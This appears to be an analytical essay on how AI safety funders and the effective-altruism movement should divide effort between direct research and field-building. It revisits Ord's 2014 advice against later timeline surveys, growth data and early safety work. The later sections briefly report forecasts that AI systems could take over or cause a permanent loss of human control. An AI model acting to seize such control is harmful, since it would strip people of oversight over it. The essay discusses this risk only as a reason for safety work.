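The main model has around 40 inputs. Cook says he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, and "sometimes no more". Several were soon out of date. For example, he and Corlouer put the wealth committed to effective altruism at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks after they published.

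Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the money for AI safety would be about half as large. In the model, halving the budget lowers U from 0.317 to 0.219. The assumed growth rate of 20% a year also depended on his fortune. Without it, the movement's wealth had grown from about $10 billion in 2015 to $15.3 billion in 2022, or roughly 6% a year. Slower growth and a smaller budget both reduce the best rate of spending.

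Earlier expected dates have the opposite effect. The medians in the table's three columns are 8, 18 and 28 years after 2022. Ord's median of 2038 was 12 years away when he published it in 2026, which falls between the first two columns. Greenblatt gives an even chance of automated AI research within five years, which is sooner than any of the three medians. The stock of research and the number of people working in the field have also grown. We can't tell the net effect of these changes without a new calculation.

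New inputs wouldn't fix some of the model's limitations. It leaves out research that others would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for late dates. This omission is harmless if outsiders do little research, but the funder's schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal. The model also doesn't let the funder delay AGI by gaining influence, although delaying AGI is one of the main reasons people want influence. Finally, the program searches for the best schedule numerically and may miss it.

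### One planner or several

Both models describe the best schedule for someone who controls all the resources. Trammell thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely right for such a planner, but that the mistakes in their version were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. A funder who controls only part of the money also has to consider what other funders will do and how they will react to her choices. This makes the problem a game, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as the modeller adds realistic detail.

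Suppose two funders have $100 million each, and the best plan for their combined money is to spend $20 million this year. If one is impatient and will spend $20 million regardless, the other should spend nothing this year, so a rate of 10% for the community means 20% for one funder and zero for the other. If each expects the other to spend the $20 million, neither spends anything. And if the impatient funder learns that her partner is saving for later years, she may spend faster. Trammell had studied a patient funder with less patient partners, and said that treating the problem as a game partly explained why he had reached different conclusions.

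Cook replied that a single planner was a good enough approximation, since the people who fund AI safety share a goal. That deals with disagreements among funders, but AI companies react to safety work too. A company might do less safety research because charities are paying for it, or more because outsiders have shown that it works. Cook thought that work by the AI risk community mostly didn't change how much effort companies put into safety. If he is wrong, a funder following a schedule that treats the companies' behaviour as fixed could spend too much or too little, depending on how the companies respond.

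## How the advice of 2014 looks in 2026

In 2014 Ord recommended about ten years of extra preparatory work before research on specific dangers took a larger share, assuming that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. That period ended around 2024, so even if nobody's forecasts had changed, a group following Ord's schedule would now be moving people into that research. Anyone who cites the essay in 2026 as a reason to keep recruiting and postpone research overlooks that it recommended this for only about ten years.

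Ord's premise also read his evidence loosely. The survey he cited gave median dates of 2040 for all the experts and 2050 for the leading researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe what appears to be the same survey, which they carried out in 2012 and 2013. The median for the whole group implied an even chance that AI would arrive within 26 years. The range of 25 to 35 years is the gap between the two medians, so it does not show when most of the risk will come.

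### What forecasters have expected since

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had asked about something easier, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

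Surveyed researchers' estimate for the arrival of AI was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. Someone who checked Ord's premise during those years would have concluded that he expected AI about twenty years too soon. The estimate fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024.

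OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the largest fall. A change in who took part may explain some of it, since AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. This change can't explain the later fall of five years, because the latest survey also used six venues.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for that survey. About 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

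The forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. It is hard to see what occupation would be left for people if machines did every task better and more cheaply. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and framing may explain part of it. The date for occupations has also moved closer, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. But anyone who trusts the date for occupations more than the date for tasks still has about seventy years, and Ord's advice for a distant danger would fully apply.

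The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

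These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That is a little over thirty years after 2026, which is still within Ord's range.

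But the panel may be too cautious. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete 80% of the time would take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. This is evidence that the experts underestimated progress over a few months on one kind of task. AGI as the institute defines it requires success in every office job, so the experts could still be right about 2050.

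Forecasters who follow AI closely expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, invites people to predict AI progress each year. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the median date in the 2025 survey for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. These forecasters chose to take part, so they may be unusually interested in fast progress, but their predictions of that year's benchmark scores were about right.

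| Who answered | When | Milestone | Date with an even chance | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions | 2040 | about 27 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2016 | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2022 | Every task | 2059 | 37 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
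| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2024 | Every task | 2042 | 18 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | 74 |
| Forecasters surveyed by AI Futures Project | 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | Non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

Some of these dates are almost the same as those Ord used. The experts he cited said 2040, and the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey said 2042. The leading researchers he cited said 2050, and so did the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. But 2050 was 36 years away in 2014 and is 24 years away now, which leaves twelve fewer years to prepare for a danger expected then.

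The earlier examples indicate how much this matters. Suppose the relevance factor rises from 0.1 to 1 over the last thirty years before a danger, and rose at the same percentage rate before that. For a danger in 2050, the factor was about 0.06 in 2014 and is about 0.16 today. Meanwhile, the working years that one extra recruit adds to a group growing by 10% a year have fallen from about 314 to 93. Together, these changes make direct work roughly eight times as valuable relative to recruiting as it was in 2014, even though the expected date of the danger is the same.

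### How "long" timelines became short

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes a similar change in how people talk about dates in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). She writes that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and that preparations could take decades. Those with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty years or so, and thought people should focus on the problems of existing systems. Toner mentions an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

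In *Broad Timelines*, Ord summarises the rest of Toner's argument, which is that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. One of his examples is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord also reproduces a chart by 80,000 Hours showing that, within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about fifty years away to about five.

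By the older usage, the dates Ord gave in 2014 fell between short and long timelines, or close to long. Even so, he thought people should start preparing immediately. Today, someone who expects AI in 25 years would count as having very long timelines, and might hear that this is a reason to relax.

A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum post sharing the essay, objects that long timelines have become short only among people Toner knows in tech circles. When someone asked a room of computational physicists two months earlier whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed, and one replied "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may know little about the newest AI, but the commenter suggests that people in AI may also underestimate how hard physics is.

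The shortest forecasts changed again during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now thought AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They had just learned of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

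Some people who read the same evidence disagreed. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely too heavily on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

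All these milestones concern AI research rather than every kind of work, so dates of 2027 and 2042 need not conflict. Even so, these dates make Ord's old premise hard to defend as a safe basis for planning. Some informed people still think the danger is at least 25 years away, but many expect it much sooner.

### How the field grew

Ord thought recruitment could bring double-digit growth, and AI safety seems to have achieved it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year between 2010 and 2025 and non-technical staff by about 30%. Its total for 2025 is about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them technical. Growth was slow until it accelerated in technical work around 2020 and in governance and advocacy around 2023.

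The author found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people worked on AI safety at each. Some of the estimates are poor. The author counted 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member thought 18 was closer. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there did relevant work. The list also omits many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the name. The list is better evidence of growth in organisations devoted to AI safety than of the total number of people doing such work.

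The figures for early years are even less reliable, because the tables give only one staff number for each organisation, along with its founding year. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 40 safety and governance workers and a founding date of 2010, but it surely did not employ 40 such people in its first year. If the growth curves use these numbers for every year since each organisation was founded, they overstate the size of the field in 2014 and understate how fast it has grown.

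The organisations in the tables that existed by the end of 2014 have about 105 workers. Treating that as the field's size in 2014 gives growth of about 24% a year up to 2025. At that rate, only 11% of all the work done by the end of 2025 was done from 2014 to 2017, and about half was done in the last three years. So if people chose badly between research and recruitment in the early years, the direct loss of research was small. Those choices may have mattered more through their effect on later growth.

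The count cannot show whether the field followed Ord's advice, because it sorts people by whether their work is technical, not by whether it is direct or preparatory. Technical workers include the staff of MATS, which trains new researchers, and non-technical workers include people drafting rules for AI systems already in use.

### What became of early safety research

People who chose in 2014 to focus on the danger from AI have had little reason to regret it so far. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, up from 5% a year earlier, and 72% of respondents wanted more safety research. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, but they show that concern about AI has spread well beyond the people who held it in 2014.

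Choosing an approach was harder, because a safety researcher in 2014 did not know what kind of system would need to be made safe. Ord points out that nine years before 2026 there were no large language models or transformers, the design those models rely on.

One piece of early work remained useful after this change. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, showed people pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was closer to what they wanted. The team trained a separate model to predict these choices, then trained the AI to behave in ways that model rated highly. They tested the method on video games and simulated robots, and taught one simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human effort. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, and as part of training ChatGPT.

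This is a clear success for early direct work, but it came only five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about research done 25 years ahead. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots would also have had a strong reason to develop something similar. The method made AI more useful, and critics argue that this brought the danger sooner. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he still stood by his reasons for the work and was not persuaded that it had done more harm than good, but he warned against treating progress on the method as progress on alignment in general. According to Zvi, in November 2026 Christiano predicted that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

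Early interpretability research has had a more mixed history. From about 2017, Chris Olah and his colleagues studied networks that recognise images, looking for small groups of artificial neurons with an identifiable function. Their findings about those networks matter little now, but researchers applied the general approach to language models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 122 workers at organisations it classes under interpretability, about a fifth of its total for technical AI safety. A third of them are at Anthropic, which Olah helped found.

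The number of people is evidence that the work attracted successors, but not that it makes AI safe. Neel Nanda worked on some of the first such studies of language models and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2025 he said that the most ambitious hope, understanding models deeply and reliably, was probably dead, though he still expected partial understanding to be useful.

MIRI tried to avoid the problem of unknown systems by looking for mathematical principles of how an ideal agent should reason, which it hoped would apply to whatever kind of AI people built. This subject, known as agent foundations, should have been unusually resistant to nearsightedness. In about 2017 MIRI also began a separate, mostly private line of research, and three years later it announced that this work had largely failed. In early 2024 it made policy and public communication its main work, because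 it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

The 2025 tables record MIRI's agent-foundations research as closed in 2024 and also list MIRI as an advocacy organisation. The groups still classed under agent foundations have only eight workers. But MIRI's decision was partly a judgement about how much time was left. Its theory might have needed another thirty years. If so, either it was a mistake to expect that much time or the work needed far more people at the start.

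We cannot estimate the average relevance factor from these three examples, because people remember them for their success or prominence. They are compatible with Ord's guess of less than a tenth. If one early project in ten keeps most of its value and the other nine keep almost none, the average is about a tenth, even though the successful project may look like proof that early research was worthwhile. Someone choosing a project needs to predict which one will last, and in 2014 agent foundations reasonably seemed the safer choice.

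### The discussion of January 2026

In January 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum's curator reshared Ord's essay and asked whether the movement should have spent the decade building up more funding, power, general expertise and community. He attached a poll on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research.

Three commenters on Ord's essay gave reasons for their answers. The first was reluctant to be very confident, because that would mean questioning a marked success, but thought the movement still had less talent and power than large problems demand. This commenter also thought other projects had several times drawn people and money away from efforts that were producing good growth. The second suggested working with, and perhaps funding, the School for Moral Ambition, founded by the writer Rutger Bregman, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider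 meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. The third said her answer rested mainly on her view that people who expect AI to arrive soon dominate the discussion more than their arguments deserve.

A shortage of talent doesn't by itself show that the movement should have recruited more, because the movement may also be short of research, and an hour could go to only one of them. The suggestion about the school is more useful, because it names something the movement could have copied. But the school recruits people for many causes, and only some of those people would have worked on existential risk. The last comment is about what people should do now rather than what they should have done in 2016, when few expected AI soon.

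Nearly all of Ord's examples of successful long projects are preparatory. In *Broad Timelines* he names Giving What We Can, which he thinks has had thousands of times the impact his own giving would have had, as well as the founding of AI governance and his book *The Precipice*. These examples show that some preparation had a very large impact, but he doesn't list the organisations founded at the same time that later closed, or the books that few people read.

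Answering the poll properly requires knowing how the field would have grown with a different division of labour. Suppose it had moved a tenth of its work from research to recruitment from 2014 onwards, and this had raised its growth from 24% to 27% a year. By 2025 it would have had 30% more people and completed about 9% more research in total, even with a smaller share doing research. But if outside events such as ChatGPT determined the growth rate, the field would have lost a tenth of its research and gained almost nobody. The acceleration of governance and advocacy in about 2023 fits the second explanation better, but the growth in technical work from 2020 began before ChatGPT. The record is compatible with both explanations because nobody observed the alternative.

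Research also helped the field grow. Christiano's early work contributed to ChatGPT, which led many people to think that advanced AI might be close, and some of them joined the field. Olah's studies gave newcomers a subject to work on, and MIRI's theory attracted people who later moved to other approaches. If the field had shifted effort from this research to recruiting, recruiters would have had less to offer.

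Even a full account of how each person came to join the community would not show whether recruiting them was better than doing more research, because that depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If it becomes dangerous in 2028, a decade of extra research might look better than a larger community that had no time to act. If it becomes dangerous in 2045, people recruited in 2016 could still have most of their best work ahead of them.
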